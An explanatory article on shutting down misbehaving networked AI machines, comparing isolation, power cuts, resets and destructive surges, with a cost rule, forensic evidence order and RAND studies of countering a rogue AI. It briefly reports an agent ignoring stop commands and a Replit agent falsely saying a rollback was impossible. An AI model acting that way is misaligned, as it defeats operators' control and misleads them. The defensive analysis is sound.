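# Emergency shutdown of networked AI machines: destroying the hardware or resetting it

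## What a destructive surge does, what a reset does, and when each costs less

Emergency shutdown means the measures operators take when machines controlled by an artificial intelligence (AI) model misbehave or appear to. The machines may be warehouse robots, driverless cars or the servers that run AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own through other programs and accounts. Because these machines share software and exchange data, a single fault can appear in hundreds of them within minutes, too fast for a technician to repair them one at a time.

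A destructive surge is a voltage or current high enough to damage electronic components permanently. A reset returns a machine or a model to an earlier saved state, the restore point, and erases later changes unless someone copied them first. Resets are routine in computing, but there is no known case of operators using a surge to stop a misbehaving AI network. The evidence on destruction comes from sabotage, engineering studies and chips that can disable or destroy themselves. Operators also have two milder measures: isolation, which cuts a machine's connections but keeps its contents intact, and an ordinary power cut. The four measures differ in how much they cost, how reliably they stop a fault and what evidence they leave for investigators.

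### Where the learned state lies

In an invented warehouse, one model runs 1,000 mobile robots that fetch shelves and carry boxes. The system's learned state, meaning everything it has acquired through training or use, is stored in several places. Central servers hold the model weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. They also hold checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Each robot carries its own copy of the weights, so that it can steer around a fallen box without waiting for the network, and its own adapted settings, such as a correction for a worn wheel. A shared database holds stored memories that the model reads when it plans, including maps, records of earlier jobs, and notes on which aisles clog at noon.

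Volatile memory is working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. A robot uses it to hold its current task, the latest camera images and the messages it has just received. The central servers store logs, including telemetry, which is the data robots send about their own operation. The model does not act on the logs, but people can use them to work out when and how the learned state changed.

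A fault can occur in any of these places, and which remedy works depends on where it is. A bad training update in the central weights reaches every robot at the next synchronisation. A false entry in the shared map misleads any robot that reads it. A corrupted plan in one robot's volatile memory affects that robot and disappears when it restarts.

AI Investigations' *First Hours*, a June 2026 playbook for AI agent incidents, lists further places outside the machines: scheduled tasks, cloud jobs, secondary agents and accounts that the agent created before anyone stopped it. A warehouse model that can place orders with suppliers or book repairs would leave similar traces in other companies' systems, and none of the four measures reaches them. The playbook is a first draft based on the public record of incidents, and its publisher says it is not yet battle-tested.

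### Isolation, power cut, reset and surge

The table shows what would remain in each place if operators used each measure on the warehouse. The reset covers both the robots and the central model, while the surge hits only the robots.

| | Isolation | Power cut to the robots | Reset | Surge on the robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central weights | Intact | Intact | Older version | Intact |
| Copies on the robots | Intact | Intact | Older version | Unusable in place; may survive in storage |
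| Stored memories | Intact | Intact | Later entries gone | Central ones intact |
| Volatile memory on the robots | Intact while power lasts | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Central logs | Intact | Intact | Intact if the reset spares them | Intact |
| Robot hardware | Intact | Intact | Intact | Ruined |

To isolate the warehouse, operators switch off its wireless network, unplug its internet link and block the robots' access to the dispatch software. Instructions from the central model stop arriving, robots can no longer pass faulty software to one another, and no data leave the building. The robots may well keep driving, since each has its own copy of the weights. Operators therefore also need a command that works without the network and stops every robot while leaving its computer on.

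Industry already has such a procedure. In *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a draft guide for manufacturers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) worked through a simulated attack, with no AI involved, on a small production line. Malicious code from a USB drive took over an operator's control screen. The line kept running, but the operator could no longer start or stop it from that screen. The operator shut the line down by hand, which in the guide means stopping the conveyor and leaving all computers powered. The team then pulled the cable to the office network, unplugged the screen, and later isolated an engineering workstation and took snapshots of it to preserve evidence.

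Operators can undo isolation by plugging the cables back in, but disconnecting a machine may itself destroy evidence. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) warns of "deadman switches", programs that wipe evidence when they detect the loss of the network. The warning concerns human intruders, but robots instructed to restart whenever they lose contact would also clear their own volatile memory by accident.

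For AI agents, AI Investigations recommends the mildest step that stops the harm. Operators first revoke the agent's passwords and access keys at the services it uses, which stops it from acting but leaves its memory intact. If that fails, they disconnect the network, then freeze the running program with its memory in place, and only as a last resort kill the program or cut the power. The playbook also describes a case that shows why operators shouldn't rely on stop commands that pass through the agent itself. An OpenClaw agent with access to an inbox kept deleting messages despite repeated stop commands, until the operator killed the process at the machine.

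A power cut stops movement and computation in every robot it reaches. Because the robots run on batteries, switching off the building's supply stops only the chargers, and the fleet keeps driving until the batteries run down. To cut power to the robots themselves, operators need a cut-off circuit inside each one or people who walk to each emergency switch. The hardware is easy to restart, but the robots then load the same weights, memories and settings as before. A restart clears a fault in volatile memory, along with most of the evidence of what caused it, but a fault in the weights returns with the first job. If the trouble does not return, that suggests the fault was in volatile memory, though an intermittent fault can give the same impression.

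A reset takes longer and has more steps:

1. Operators bring the robots to rest and copy their present state, if they want to keep it.
2. They establish when the fault began and choose the latest restore point from before that moment.
3. They check the restore point itself for corruption.
4. They load the older weights, memories and settings onto the central servers, and from there onto every robot.
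5. They restart a few robots under observation, then the rest.

The order of loading in the fourth step matters because if operators reset the robots but forget the central servers, the next synchronisation brings the faulty version back. A robot that was in a repair bay with a flat battery during the reset can also return weeks later with the old software.

The value of a reset depends on the restore point. A recent one preserves more of what the system has learned but is more likely to contain the fault. If the warehouse saves its state every night and someone notices on Friday a fault that entered on Tuesday afternoon, operators must restore Monday night's copy and lose four days' learning. A reset can't remove a flaw older than every available restore point. Operators therefore need evidence of when the fault entered. In the simulated attack, Powell and colleagues used logs to trace the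 trouble to a USB drive that someone had inserted shortly before the screen failed, and to one named file. They then knew which program to replace from a clean backup.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), NIST's current general guide to incident response, recommends the same precautions for ordinary computer systems. Staff should check backups for signs of compromise or damage before using them, and correct the root cause before returning a restored system to work. If they skip the correction, the same fault can recur even though the hardware is undamaged.

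In a destructive surge, operators or a built-in circuit send excessive voltage through the robots' power or data lines, which burns out the processors and motor controllers and permanently disables the robots. The surge does not reach robots that are away from the charger or have lost their connection to the trigger, so they keep running. Whether the data on the ruined robots survive depends on which components fail. The surge does not affect the central weights, the checkpoints or the shared database. The warehouse must buy new robots, which then load their software from the same servers, so if the fault is in the weights, the surge stops it only until the replacements arrive. A surge aimed at the central servers instead would destroy the main copy of the weights but leave 1,000 copies on the robots, as well as any backups elsewhere.

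NIST accepts in its 2025 guide that an organisation may have to replace the hardware of all the compromised systems when an intruder is highly sophisticated and investigators cannot establish everything the intruder did. Malicious code may remain where a reset does not reach. In the factory simulation, the team swapped the affected screen for a spare. Powell and colleagues noted that another plant might reset the old screen to its factory settings instead, and left the choice to each plant's judgement of risk. A robot that operators have unplugged and shelved costs as much to replace as one that a surge has ruined, but it can still go to a laboratory for examination. Compared with unplugging, a surge is faster, works on machines that nobody can get to, and guarantees that nobody switches them on again, so it is worth considering only where one of these advantages matters.

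### The order in which investigators preserve evidence

Investigators first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest, a rule usually called the order of volatility. It has changed little in twenty years. Brezinski and Killalea's list starts with the registers and cache, small stores inside the processor whose contents change constantly. Next come network tables, the list of running processes and main memory, then temporary files, the disk, logs on other machines, the physical layout and finally the archives. NIST gave a very similar sequence in its 2022 framework for digital forensics in industrial control systems, but allowed exceptions. For example, if valuable data on a hard drive are about to change, investigators should copy the drive before the memory.

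Applied to the warehouse, the rule produces roughly this order:

1. Volatile memory on the robots and servers, including the plans in progress and the model's context window (the text and data that a model has before it while it works).
2. Files on each robot: its copy of the weights, its settings, its local memories and logs.
3. Central records: the exact version of the weights in use, the shared map, dispatch orders, telemetry.
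4. The position and load of each robot, in photographs.
5. Checkpoints and backups, which change least.

Cutting the power erases everything in volatile memory, which can be the most informative evidence, before anyone has looked at it. *So You Think You've Been Compromised…*, a fact sheet from NCCIC, a US government cybersecurity centre, notes that this memory often contains information that exists nowhere else, and that some advanced malware erases every sign of itself except the code in memory that it needs to run. The centre tells responders to leave the system on and to capture memory first, then an image of the hard drive. For AI agents, according to AI Investigations, the context window and other working memory are often the only record of why the agent acted as it did.

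An orderly shutdown does further damage because the computer runs commands that write to the hard drive as it shuts down. Brezinski and Killalea added that an intruder may have altered these commands to destroy evidence. Pulling the plug avoids running the commands but still loses the contents of memory.

Much of this evidence is lost before anyone suspects an incident. Industrial systems break down from mechanical and electrical faults more often than from attacks, and the early symptoms look alike. Maintenance crews usually respond by restarting the equipment, but NIST warned in its 2022 framework that a simple reset of a workstation can delete its volatile memory. A warehouse technician who restarts twelve stalled robots may erase the best evidence of a fault in the model, even though restarting them is reasonable because the usual cause is a dirty sensor. The framework recommends keeping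 the maintenance crew and the security analysts in contact from the first alert, without treating every breakdown as an attack.

Even when operators have a suspicion, collecting data delays the return to work. The 2022 framework recommends gathering as much data as possible during normal operation, automating collection during the event, and moving the longer analysis to a separate laboratory. This advice matters more for a large fleet. If each of the 1,000 robots had 16 gigabytes of volatile memory (another invented figure), a full capture would total 16 terabytes, and the operators have just switched off the robots' wireless network. A sensible compromise would be to keep a sample of robots powered and isolated, including some that misbehaved and some that did not, and to reset the rest.

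NCCIC advises against disconnecting a machine immediately, before evidence is captured, because an attacker who notices may remove the malware that investigators need. It also acknowledges that a connected machine may keep leaking data and infecting others, so it recommends weighing both risks before deciding. The argument for staying connected is much weaker when the problem is a defective model and there is no attacker.

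Official guidance barely covers evidence specific to AI. NIST (2006) released its *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* long before anyone stored learned state in a fleet of robots. The general guide dates from 2025, but Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, was still asking in May which incidents would justify new guidance on AI. Nelson also observed that the 2025 edition does not assume that defenders use AI. For now, advice on context windows and model versions comes from unofficial sources such as AI Investigations.

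Two pieces of that advice apply to resets. Operators should immediately record the exact model version and settings in use, because providers update models without notice and within weeks nobody can tell what was running. They should also keep whatever the model outputs about its own behaviour as evidence, but not assume it is true. In an incident at Replit, a company that offers an AI coding agent, the agent's messages falsely stated that a rollback was impossible. Operators who believed such a message might abandon a reset that would have worked.

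A surge leaves investigators with less evidence than a power cut does. It clears the volatile memory, may also damage storage, and prevents investigators from running the faulty machine again. NIST noted that an industrial controller's behaviour can be hard to understand without examining the controller in real time. The same is probably true of a robot whose fault depends on its own worn wheels and adapted settings. After a surge, investigators would have the central logs and the weights, and would have to reproduce the fault on a different robot.

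### The break-even rule

Suppose that an alarm has gone off and the operators must choose between a reset and destruction. Six quantities bear on the cost. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is right, *f* the chance that a reset fails to stop a real fault, and *g* the chance that destruction fails to stop it. *H* is the harm if the fault continues. *D* and *R* are the costs of destruction and of a reset, the value of lost evidence included. Operators pay *D* or *R* whether or not the alarm was right; they suffer *H* only if the fault is real and their measure fails. The expected costs, meaning each possible cost multiplied by its probability and added up, are:

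Reset: *R* + *pfH*

Destruction: *D* + *pgH*

Destruction costs less when the second sum is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

***p*(*f* − *g*)*H* > *D* − *R***

The left side is the harm that destroying the hardware would prevent but a reset would not, discounted for the chance that the alarm is false. The right side is the extra cost of destroying the hardware instead of resetting it.

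The following figures are invented. Destroying the 1,000 robots costs $40 million, of which $30 million ($30,000 a robot) is for new hardware and $10 million is lost service. A reset costs $1 million, so destruction costs $39 million more. The alarm has a 20% chance (*p*) of being right. If the fault is real, a reset fails to stop it in 30% of cases (*f*), perhaps because the flaw is older than the restore point, and destruction fails in 5% (*g*), perhaps because some robots escape the surge. Choosing destruction therefore lowers the chance of a continuing fault by *p*(*f* − *g*), which is 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. Destruction is cheaper only if the harm from a continuing fault exceeds $39 million divided by 0.05, which is $780 million.

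Suppose the replacement robots load their software from the central servers, and that software is sometimes at fault. The chance that destruction fails rises from 0.05 to 0.20, and the threshold rises to $1.95 billion. If the fault is certainly in the central weights and nobody corrects them, destruction fails at least as often as a reset. The left side of the inequality is then zero or negative, so no amount of harm makes a surge on the robots the cheaper choice.

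The threshold also moves with the reliability of the alarm:

| Chance that the alarm is right | Threshold for *H* if destruction fails in 5% of cases | Threshold for *H* if it fails in 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $3.12 billion | $7.80 billion |
| 0.20 | $780 million | $1.95 billion |
| 0.50 | $312 million | $780 million |
| 0.90 | $173 million | $433 million |

These figures exclude the value of evidence. With the original probabilities, every $1 million worth of evidence that destruction ruins and a reset preserves raises the threshold by $20 million.

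The rule favours destruction because it treats the choice as final. Operators who reset first can still destroy the robots if the reset fails, provided that they notice the failure and the surge still works. If a continuing fault would cause $1 billion of harm, well above the $780 million threshold, destroying the robots at once has an expected cost of $50 million, and a reset alone has one of $61 million. If operators instead reset first, discover any failure after $100 million of harm, and only then destroy the robots, the expected cost drops to about $12 million. This assumes the same 5% chance that destruction fails. The cost is lower because in 94% of cases the operators never pay for new robots. Immediate destruction would cost less only if more than about $765 million of the harm occurred before anyone noticed that the reset had failed. Immediate destruction therefore suits faults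 that do nearly all their damage quickly, or that would disable the means of destruction in the meantime.

Nobody knows these probabilities, because there are no records of surges against AI fleets from which to estimate *g*, and *f* depends on the age of a fault that operators have not yet found. The chance that the alarm is right is probably low in a new installation, since machines often break down for ordinary reasons, but in the first minutes an operator can hardly tell 10% from 20%. If the harm is $1 billion and the other figures are unchanged, the cheaper choice changes when that chance reaches 15.6%. A team that cannot tell whether the chance is above or below 15.6% has a good reason to isolate the robots and find out more before it does anything irreversible.

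Some harm has no agreed monetary value. AI Investigations ranks harm to people first, then irreversible loss of data, then loss of money and reputation, and it always puts safety before evidence. If a robot is pressing someone against a shelf, operators should not stop to estimate *f*. They should use the fastest measure that stops the robot safely, usually its emergency switch, and accept the loss of whatever was in its volatile memory.

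The inequality leaves out the harm that accumulates while people deliberate. NIST warns in its 2025 guide that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, since the attacker may use the time to reach other systems. It recommends settling the criteria beforehand and writing down which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. In the simulated factory, the response plan already authorised the operator to stop the affected unit when a screen failed with moderate consequences, though staff still met before the shutdown to identify the incident, judge its severity and decide whether stopping the unit was the best course. A warehouse could likewise authorise a named person on each shift to isolate or reset robots. A standing authorisation for a surge is harder to defend because, at the invented 20%, four alarms in five would destroy $30 million of working robots for nothing.

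## Destroying hardware with a surge: one college's computers and RAND's study of a nuclear pulse

On 14 February 2019, a former student plugged a surge device into 66 computers at the College of Saint Rose in Albany, New York, as well as many monitors and computer-equipped podiums. The case shows what it costs to destroy several dozen machines in one day, though it was sabotage unrelated to AI. That August, a federal court sentenced him to 12 months in prison, followed by a year of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $58,471, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Former Student Sentenced For Destroying Computers at The College of St. Rose* (2019).

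The security news site Dark Reading, in *Former Student Admits to USB Killer Attack*, divided the total into $51,109 for equipment and $7,362 for staff time spent on investigation and repair. The equipment cost about $774 per computer, or less if the monitors and podiums are counted separately. Neither figure includes what the college lost while its rooms had no working computers. If the 66 machines had been warehouse robots at a hypothetical $30,000 each, replacing them would have cost nearly $2 million, and labour would have been a much smaller share of the bill.

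When prosecutors charged the man in February, they counted "more than 50" computers (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Student Charged with Damaging Computers at Albany College*, 2019). The figure of 66 comes from his guilty plea in April (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Student Pleads Guilty to Destroying Computers*, 2019). He also admitted in the plea that he had filmed himself destroying the computers, so prosecutors had unusually good evidence.

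He had to reach every machine in person. Anyone who can reach a misbehaving robot can also press its emergency switch or remove its battery, which stops it just as quickly and leaves no damaged hardware to replace. A surge is faster only if a circuit inside each machine delivers it on command or if it comes from a distance.

### How overvoltage ruins a machine

The device used at the college looks like a USB memory stick. It takes power from the port, stores it, and releases it back in a rapid series of surges. If the voltage exceeds what a chip can tolerate, the thin insulating layers inside can break down. Current then flows along unintended paths, and the heat melts wires and silicon.

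Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, examined such damage under the microscope. They studied an airbag control module, which also records crash data, from a 2021 Mercedes-Benz Sprinter van. Its processor and memory chip had visible holes in their casings. Inside the memory chip, metal wires had melted and evaporated, part of the silicon had evaporated, and molten gold from a connecting wire had filled the cavity. The investigators inferred local temperatures above 3,000 °C.

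They could not establish the cause but described one sequence of events that would fit the damage. An electromagnetic pulse induces a high voltage on an unconnected pin of the processor and causes a short circuit inside the chip. The resulting current burns through a wire. The power supply, which has suddenly lost its load, overshoots to more than 12 volts and destroys the memory chip, which tolerates at most 6.5 volts.

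The current damaged only the parts it passed through. It burned the connections at the edge of the memory chip, where power and signals enter, but didn't damage the middle, where the data were stored, a few hundred micrometres from the melted area. Chips of this type hold each bit as a small trapped electric charge, which stays in place without power. A surge can therefore stop a machine from using a chip without changing the data stored on it.

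### What investigators can still read after a surge

In *Killing Your Device via Your USB Port*, Angelopoulou, Pourmoafi and colleagues investigated whether a criminal could use a surge device to destroy evidence. They plugged a commercially sold device, the USB Killer, into two laptops and two desktops. One laptop and one desktop had a conventional hard disk, and the other two computers had solid-state drives, which store data on flash memory chips. All four computers stopped working within a fraction of a second, with a spark, a wisp of smoke and a smell of burnt electronics.

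The team then connected each drive to a forensic workstation through a device that prevents writing to the drive. All four drives worked, and all their data were accessible. The memory modules and graphics cards also worked in another computer, though the modules would have lost their contents when the power went off. Only the motherboards had failed. The manufacturer had warned that a surge might damage a drive's controller so badly that retrieving the data would be impractical, but this did not happen in any of the four tests.

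The team tested only four computers, all already too old for daily use. Their drives were separate parts that the team could unplug. Many compact devices, including robots, have their storage soldered to the same board as the processor, so an investigator would have to remove the memory chips and read them elsewhere, a method forensic specialists call "chip-off". According to *Data Recovery via Advanced Failure Analysis Techniques*, a research programme at Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, chip-off can work when a device is dead but the data inside its chips are intact. It cannot recover data from some damaged devices.

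The van's memory chip was one of these, because its own connections had burnt out. Skorobogatov and Vertal recovered the data by looking at the charges directly:

1. They bought new chips of the same model, filled them with known test data and practised on them, which also gave them a map of where the chip puts each bit.
2. They polished the damaged chip away from behind until only a few thousandths of a millimetre of silicon remained, and removed the rest chemically.
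3. They imaged the charges in the memory cells with a scanning electron microscope and converted the picture into ones and zeros.
4. They checked the result against the chip's error-correction codes, six extra bits for every 32 bits of data, and found no errors.
5. They wrote the data to the memory of an identical undamaged module, adjusting settings specific to each unit, and read it with standard crash-analysis software.

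The recovered record covered the five seconds before the crash. The driver began braking about four and a half seconds before impact and slowed from 54 to 19 kilometres an hour.

Investigators of an AI fault could not count on the same success. The chip held 16 kilobytes, while a robot's copy of its model weights might take up 16 gigabytes, about a million times as much, on flash memory with far smaller cells. The laboratory cost more than several hundred thousand euros, and the two investigators have kept parts of their method secret, so others cannot easily repeat it. They say encryption would not have stopped them, but this chip was not encrypted. Still, an operator who burns out a memory chip cannot assume that its contents are gone.

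A surge aimed at the storage itself damages the data more, but still unpredictably. Hackaday's *Self Destructing USB Drive Releases the Magic Smoke* (2023) describes a hobbyist's memory stick designed to destroy itself when an unauthorised person uses it. Early versions corrupted only some of the data. A later one visibly burst the controller chip, and the flash memory did not respond even after the builder replaced the controller. This rules out the easy ways of reading the memory, but its cells may still have held data, since the van's chip had also been unresponsive.

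| What the surge hit | What failed | Data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Four computers, through a USB port (Angelopoulou and colleagues) | Motherboards | All readable with ordinary forensic tools |
| Van's crash recorder, probably through its power supply (Skorobogatov and Vertal) | Processor and memory chip | All recovered in a specialised laboratory |
| Memory stick, early version (Hackaday) | Part of the stored data | Partly corrupted |
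| Memory stick, later version (Hackaday) | Controller; flash unresponsive | Unreadable after a controller swap |

Conventional hard disks have moving parts that can fail as well. *Hard Drive Not Working After Power Outage*, by the data-recovery company Gillware, lists a shorted control board, crashed read/write heads, a seized motor and damaged platters among the possible results of a power cut or surge. *Best Practices for Handling Damaged Hard Drives*, by SWGDE, a working group on digital evidence, warns that the usual copying procedure can destroy data on a failing drive and says that only people with the proper training should attempt recovery. A technician who switches a robot back on after a surge to see whether it still works could destroy data that survived the surge.

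These results explain why a surge is a poor way to erase data. The 2014 edition of NIST's guidance on sanitizing storage media treats data as destroyed only when recovery is infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. The physical methods it lists for this are shredding, disintegrating, pulverising, melting and incinerating, and a surge is not among them. A surge is also harder to check than shredding, which leaves visible fragments, because it typically destroys the connection an operator would use to see whether the data are still there.

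Data can also outlast the machine because people reuse the parts. For *In Search of Lost Data* (2025), researchers bought 614 low-cost USB drives, sold as new on the Chinese market, and recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them, about 12%. They linked the leftover data to the trade in second-hand flash chips. If a warehouse sold its burnt-out robots for scrap, a working memory chip could end up in another product with part of the model still on it. To destroy every copy of a faulty model, operators would have to shred the storage after the surge.

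Investigators may be able to recover logs, settings and the exact version of the weights from storage that survives the surge. But Angelopoulou and colleagues expected a USB Killer to leave no identifying trace apart from the damage, and they left open whether an examiner could exclude other causes. Operators who order a surge should record who ordered it, when and why, because the burnt boards may not show that it was deliberate.

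### RAND's study of a nuclear pulse

The largest surge that anyone has seriously examined as a defence against AI would come from nuclear weapons. Vermeer (2025) studied this option in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which RAND, an American policy research organisation, published in November 2025. He asked what the United States could do about a rogue AI, which he defined as a system that operates outside human control and in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. He considered only an extreme case, in which the AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

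He also considered only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. This excluded cutting power to particular data centres or separating parts of a network, though he expected any overall strategy to include such steps. It also excluded microwave weapons and strikes on power stations, which seemed too hard to extend to the whole world. The three remaining options were a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI that would fight the rogue system.

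A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse with three parts. The first is very fast and intense, the second resembles the effects of lightning, and the third is slower and interacts with the Earth's magnetic field. The first matters most for computers because it induces high voltages in any conductor. At the standard peak strength Vermeer used, 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long picks up 500 volts, which may be enough to ruin small components connected to it. Longer wires collect more energy, so equipment on long cables is more vulnerable.

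The number of weapons needed depends on the area each one covers. A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak strength, and only about 100,000 square kilometres receive more than three quarters of it. Vermeer estimated that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States, roughly 8 million square kilometres, at more than three quarters of peak strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. Bigger bombs would help little, because the peak strength levels off as the explosive power rises. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, since each one ionises the atmosphere, and nobody knows how long the atmosphere takes to recover.

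These numbers are rough, since Vermeer derived the areas from a figure in a 2010 study of the US power grid. He noted that fewer weapons would suffice against a short list of known targets, such as one country's data centres. But authorities with such a list can cut the power at those addresses instead.

Whether the computers would fail is much less certain than the field strength. Some would suffer permanent damage and others would only need a restart, depending on the length and direction of the wires, the casing, the design of the device and whether it was switched on. Most electronics have some protection against static electricity, which would help to an unknown degree. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to a tenth, so the same one-centimetre antenna would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Vermeer thought such shielding especially likely at large computing facilities,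 which would be the main targets. He concluded that the effects probably can't be known without setting off an actual pulse.

The bench tests cannot fill this gap. The USB device and the van's faulty power supply both sent current into a circuit through a direct connection, whereas a pulse induces voltages in many wires at once. Damage also depends on the current and its duration, not just the voltage. The tests do suggest that a computer's failure is weak evidence that the model stored on it has been destroyed. If a pulse burnt out the processors in a data centre but not the drives, anyone who moved the drives to working machines could start the model again.

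A pulse is more likely to disrupt the power grid than to destroy the computers. Vermeer expected that it might interrupt electricity transmission and distribution even where it did not destroy electronics directly. That could cut power to the AI, but it would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps, telephone networks and the people trying to respond. He therefore required that any attack harm the AI's ability to reach its goals more than humanity's ability to survive and fight back. An AI with shielded robots or backups might recover before people did, in which case the attack would have hurt humanity more.

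To another country with nuclear weapons, American warheads exploding overhead would look exactly like the start of a nuclear war. Unless the United States had convinced it beforehand of their real purpose, it might respond with its own. Vermeer pointed out that replacing one existential threat with another would achieve little.

A pulse is therefore a sensible choice only if four conditions hold: the computers fail, enough weapons are available, the AI is harmed more than its opponents, and nobody retaliates. Using more weapons would damage more computers but also make retaliation more likely. Vermeer gave no probabilities, but thought it might be "extremely unlikely" that all four conditions could be met, particularly for a global attack. He preferred cutting power to a data centre or a region wherever the targets are known.

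Vermeer viewed the two alternatives only slightly more favourably. The first is for the United States to try to shut down the internet through the companies that route most of its traffic, through the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, or by disconnecting the main exchange points and undersea cables. The address servers look the easiest to shut down, because nine of their 12 operators are based in the United States, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. The routing companies are mostly abroad, and the physical network has too many alternative paths to cut them all. Any of these measures would at best contain the AI, while depriving people of a network they need for the response. The second alternative is specialised AI that would either spread through computers and use up the resources the rogue system needs, or find the system and delete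 it. Vermeer considered this relatively more likely to work but highly speculative, because a program strong enough to defeat the rogue system might itself escape control. He put more weight on prevention and on plans agreed with other countries before a crisis.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Vermeer assumed that the authorities already knew they were facing a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a second RAND study, which he co-wrote, dealt with the period before they know. It reported on four two-hour runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", which RAND began in the spring of 2025. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

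In the first of two turns, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. Their motives are unknown.

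Fifty people took part across the four runs. Seven were current or former senior officials of the rank the exercise simulated, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One of the 12 players in the third run had government experience, compared with all 11 in the fourth. The results therefore show how people close to government reason about such a crisis, but are weak evidence of what a particular cabinet would do.

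In all four runs the players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Necessary partner |

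The players thought these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close help in locking down networks. They therefore wanted a way to attribute an attack quickly, find out who owned or had created the agents, and tell an accident from a deliberate act.

The players also looked for what Smith and colleagues called "no-regret" responses, measures that would be right whoever was responsible. They named stronger defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, the isolation of data centres that might be compromised, and plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. They discussed electromagnetic pulse weapons only in the second turn, once they knew they were dealing with a rogue AI. These weapons were at the severe end of a range of options that began with isolating a single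 data centre. The players also wanted to be able to reset infrastructure to backups if the agents had compromised it beyond easy recovery.

Many players doubted that the United States could carry out even the milder steps. They did not know which machines were most at risk, whether a coordinated shutdown was possible, or how to arrange one with manufacturers, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case an attacker had already taken over the software.

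### Destroying machines before anyone knows who is to blame

No group in the exercise destroyed the machines before looking for the culprit, and the scenario revealed the culprit in the second turn without anyone having to work it out. The effect a surge would have had on the investigation can therefore only be inferred.

If officials in the first turn could have burnt out every affected car and drone in Los Angeles, the killing there might have stopped. But the surge would also have erased the vehicles' volatile memory, and with it perhaps the only record of why an AI agent had acted. Malicious files from a human attacker are more likely to remain on a drive. Investigators who found such a file might blame a foreign government for an attack in which an AI agent had used that government's tools.

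Investigators may also recover the surviving data too late to help the players, who had one week between turns. Reading an undamaged drive from a burnt-out car could take hours, but a chip with damaged connections needs a specialised laboratory, and Skorobogatov and Vertal had to practise on new chips before working on the original. The government would also depend on the records of manufacturers and network operators for information about the AI's behaviour. A surge inside the vehicles would spare those records, but a nuclear pulse might destroy them and could also leave the laboratories without electricity.

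In a hypothetical case, officials think it 60% likely that a state is responsible and 40% likely that a rogue AI is, and acting against the wrong one would cost $100 billion. If they act against the state now, their expected loss from a mistake is $40 billion. If evidence from the machines would reduce the chance of a mistake to 10%, the expected loss falls to $10 billion. The evidence is then worth $30 billion, and the break-even rule should count its loss as a cost of destroying the machines.

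If the attack causes $5 billion of damage a day, however, waiting a week for the analysis costs $35 billion, and immediate destruction becomes the better choice. This holds only if destruction would end the damage and a milder measure would not. If isolation or an emergency switch would stop the machines, officials can avoid the daily damage and keep the evidence.

Even when destruction is unavoidable, officials could keep a sample of the cars powered and isolated, as with the warehouse robots. This would also suit the players who wanted to capture copies of the AI model for study. A surge device in each car would let operators choose which cars to spare, whereas a nuclear pulse would spare whichever machines happened to have better shielding.

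Members of the public could destroy the evidence without an order from officials. In two of the four runs, the players discussed what to tell citizens. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others objected that vigilantes could wreck systems needed to end the crisis. The players did not reach agreement in either run.

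## Replacing or resetting thousands of networked devices: the Viasat modems and the VPNFilter routers

Players in RAND's exercise doubted that the government could coordinate a shutdown of machines scattered across the country. Two earlier incidents show how much work it takes to recover devices spread over thousands of homes and offices. In 2022 an attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Europe. In 2018 security researchers found malicious software on about half a million routers, the boxes that connect a home or small office to the internet. Neither case involves AI, and a router has almost no learned state to lose apart from its owner's settings. But reaching every machine would be about as hard with a fleet of driverless cars or delivery robots.

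### Viasat: undamaged modems that could not connect

On 24 February 2022, tens of thousands of modems dropped off KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat, and did not try to reconnect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that an attacker had sent the modems commands that overwrote key data in their flash memory, leaving them unable to join the network. The attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The EU's cybersecurity agency put the number of affected devices at 27,000 or more, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

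Viasat examined affected modems and found no damage to their electronics and no tampering with their software images. It concluded that a factory reset, which returns a device to its original state, would fully restore them.

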